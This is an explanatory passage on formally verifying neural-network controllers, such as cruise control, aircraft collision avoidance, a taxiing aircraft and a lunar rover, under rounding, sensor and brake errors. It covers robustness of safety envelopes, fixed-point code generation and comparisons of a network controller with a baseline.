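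Some proved envelopes fail this test for every positive δ. Suppose a robot is at distance p from a wall and may only move towards it, at any speed v with Tv ≤ p. When the robot touches the wall, its only permitted speed is zero, and even the smallest forward error causes a collision. Stopping earlier only delays the collision, because small errors can move the robot forward in every cycle. If the robot may also reverse, it can choose a velocity with p − T(v + δ) ≥ 0, and the envelope becomes robust as long as δ is at most half the robot's top speed.

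The cruise-control envelope from the 2024 study was not robust either, because it relied on exact full braking at the edge of J. The researchers revised it and proved the new version safe and robust.

A simple way to allow for errors is to reserve enough distance for braking at B − δ. The Lie derivative of 2(B − δ)p − v² is 2v(B − δ − a), which is non-negative while the gap is closing and the car brakes at B − δ or more. With B = 5 and δ = 0.1, the distance reserved at 20 metres per second increases from 40 to about 40.8 metres.

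The check on the network gains one variable for the error. The output plus any error between −δ and δ must satisfy the monitor in every state of J. If it does, a tool called Daisy generates code in fixed-point arithmetic, which stores each number with a fixed number of binary places, and proves that the code's error stays within δ. Teuber and colleagues applied this to four networks, and all four passed:

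| Network | Check with exact arithmetic | Check with errors | Code generation | Machine cycles per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, any acceleration | 2.0 min | 9.3 min | 1.5 h | 567 |
| Cruise control, three actions | 59 s | 1 min | 2.0 h | 579 |
| Aircraft, after "do not climb" | 18.9 min | 27.5 min | 1.7 h | 655 |
| Aircraft, after "do not descend" | 15.8 min | 19.1 min | 1.8 h | 656 |

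The cycle counts come from a chip-design tool, not from running hardware. The first network's acceleration may be off by 1.0, which is 1 percent of full braking on the scale of the 2024 study. Daisy can give different variables different precision, but this saved only 2 to 6 percent of the bits and almost no computing time. With uniform precision, the aircraft networks needed 42 bits per number. This may be more than they need, because Daisy calculates an upper bound on the error.

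Three of the four networks choose among fixed options by comparing their scores. When two scores are nearly equal, rounding can change the choice, however precise the chip. The proof must therefore show that both options are safe in such states.

### Estimates instead of the true state

The same game can include sensor errors if Angel also shifts the measurement before Demon decides. For the robot, the researchers proved a hand-written speed formula safe for unlimited time with errors of up to 0.25 in both the measured position and the chosen speed. Their proofs for the trained networks cover only output errors.

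Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, handle larger estimation errors, but only up to a time limit. They assume that the controller receives the true state plus an error within known bounds. For each state on a grid, they compute how close to a failure the worst sequence of errors could bring the system before the time limit. For a neural-network controller, α,β-CROWN first bounds the output over all the estimates the controller might receive in that state. The calculation is numerical, so the result also depends on the grid being fine enough.

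In their first case study, an aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline. A network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images, and a simple formula turns the estimates into steering commands. Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on simulated runway images. They verified that the aircraft stays within the limit for 20 seconds from a given starting position, provided the errors stay within bounds that cover up to 99.68 percent of those observed. With bounds covering 99.7 percent, the original steering formula was no longer safe, but the method found other formulas that were.

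The bounds covered 99.68 percent of the errors in the test images. If the aircraft processed ten images per second and their errors were independent, there would be about a 47 percent chance that at least one error in 20 seconds exceeded the bounds. The guarantee would then no longer apply, although one such error need not cause an accident. Fog or unfamiliar runway markings could make large errors more common than in the test images.

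The second case study concerns a lunar rover that navigates by camera in the dark. Its position error may grow by 10 centimetres per second in each direction until it switches on its headlights, which use a lot of energy. Lin and colleagues calculated how long the rover can safely drive without light from each state. For comparison, they simulated 10,000 runs with random errors from every grid state, but the simulations missed many of the unsafe states that the worst-case analysis found.

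### Errors that both controllers share

A comparison between two controllers can still hold under modelling errors that invalidate a safety contract. Suppose the gap is 45 metres and initially closes at 20 metres per second. The baseline brakes at 4.5 metres per second squared and the network at 5. With perfect brakes, the network leaves a gap of 5 metres and the baseline about 0.6. If the brakes deliver only 80 percent of the commanded force, both cars crash, but the network's car hits at 6.3 metres per second and the baseline's at 8.7.

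This holds more generally for two sampled cars with common decision times. The earlier proof showed that the network's gap closes no faster than the baseline's at the start and end of each cycle. If the brakes deliver a fraction θ of the commanded acceleration, the difference in v at the end of the cycle is

```
(1 − θ)·(v₁ − v₂)  +  θ·[ (v₁ + T·f(p₁, v₁)) − (v₂ + T·g(p₂, v₂)) ]
```

Both parts are non-negative for every θ between 0 and 1, so the order still holds, even if θ changes from cycle to cycle. However, the check on the two controllers must also cover states outside J, because cars with weak brakes can leave J.

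Other shared errors cancel completely. A slope adds the same amount to both accelerations, and so does a change of speed by the car in front. The front car can therefore change speed, as long as it behaves identically in both runs. If both controllers' sensors are wrong by the same amount, their readings stay in the same order as the true states, so the original check covers those readings as long as it includes the shifted values.

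Comparing the cars at the same gap is less robust, because they may reach that gap at different times. Suppose the baseline coasts until it needs full braking to keep 1 metre of distance. The network does the same but also brakes fully whenever the closing speed exceeds 2 metres per second. Both react continuously and start 101 metres away, closing at 20 metres per second. The baseline's car stops approaching after 7 seconds. The network's car is never faster at the same gap, but it is still approaching after 30 seconds. If the brakes fail after 10 seconds, only the network's car crashes.

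### Errors on one side only

An error that affects only the network can reverse the comparison. Suppose the baseline uses radar and brakes fully once the gap is 45 metres or less, while the network uses a camera and starts braking at 47. At a closing speed of 20 metres per second, the network normally stops with 7 metres left and the baseline with 5. If the camera overestimates the gap by 8 metres, the network starts braking at 39 metres and crashes at about 3 metres per second. The network still dominates the baseline when both are given the true gap, but here it acts on the camera's estimate.

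The comparison can include such an error if its size has a limit. The earlier query for sampled cars compared the network's action with the baseline's in nearby states, because the cars move up to 2 metres between decisions. If the network's estimate of the gap can also be wrong by up to e metres, the query becomes

```
|p₁ − p₂| ≤ 2 + e ∧ |v₁ − v₂| ≤ 0.5 ∧ f(p₁, v₁) < g(p₂, v₂)
```

For e = 8, the network must start braking at an estimated gap of 55 metres. The check is no harder than before, but the network has to brake earlier to make up for the less accurate sensor.

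Rounding in the network causes a different problem, because where the baseline brakes fully, the network cannot brake harder to compensate for an error. But it can output B + δ or more and let a limiter reduce the command to B, so that a rounding error of up to δ has no effect. Errors in the brakes occur after the limiter, so it cannot remove them, but they affect both controllers.

In the rover study, Lin and colleagues analysed a network and the conventional planning controller it imitates under the same error bounds. The network's potentially unsafe region was larger for every time limit. This does not prove the network is less safe, because the bounds on its output are loose, while those on the planner's are exact. The analysis also uses the worst error for each controller separately, so it cannot show which would do better when both receive the same wrong estimate.
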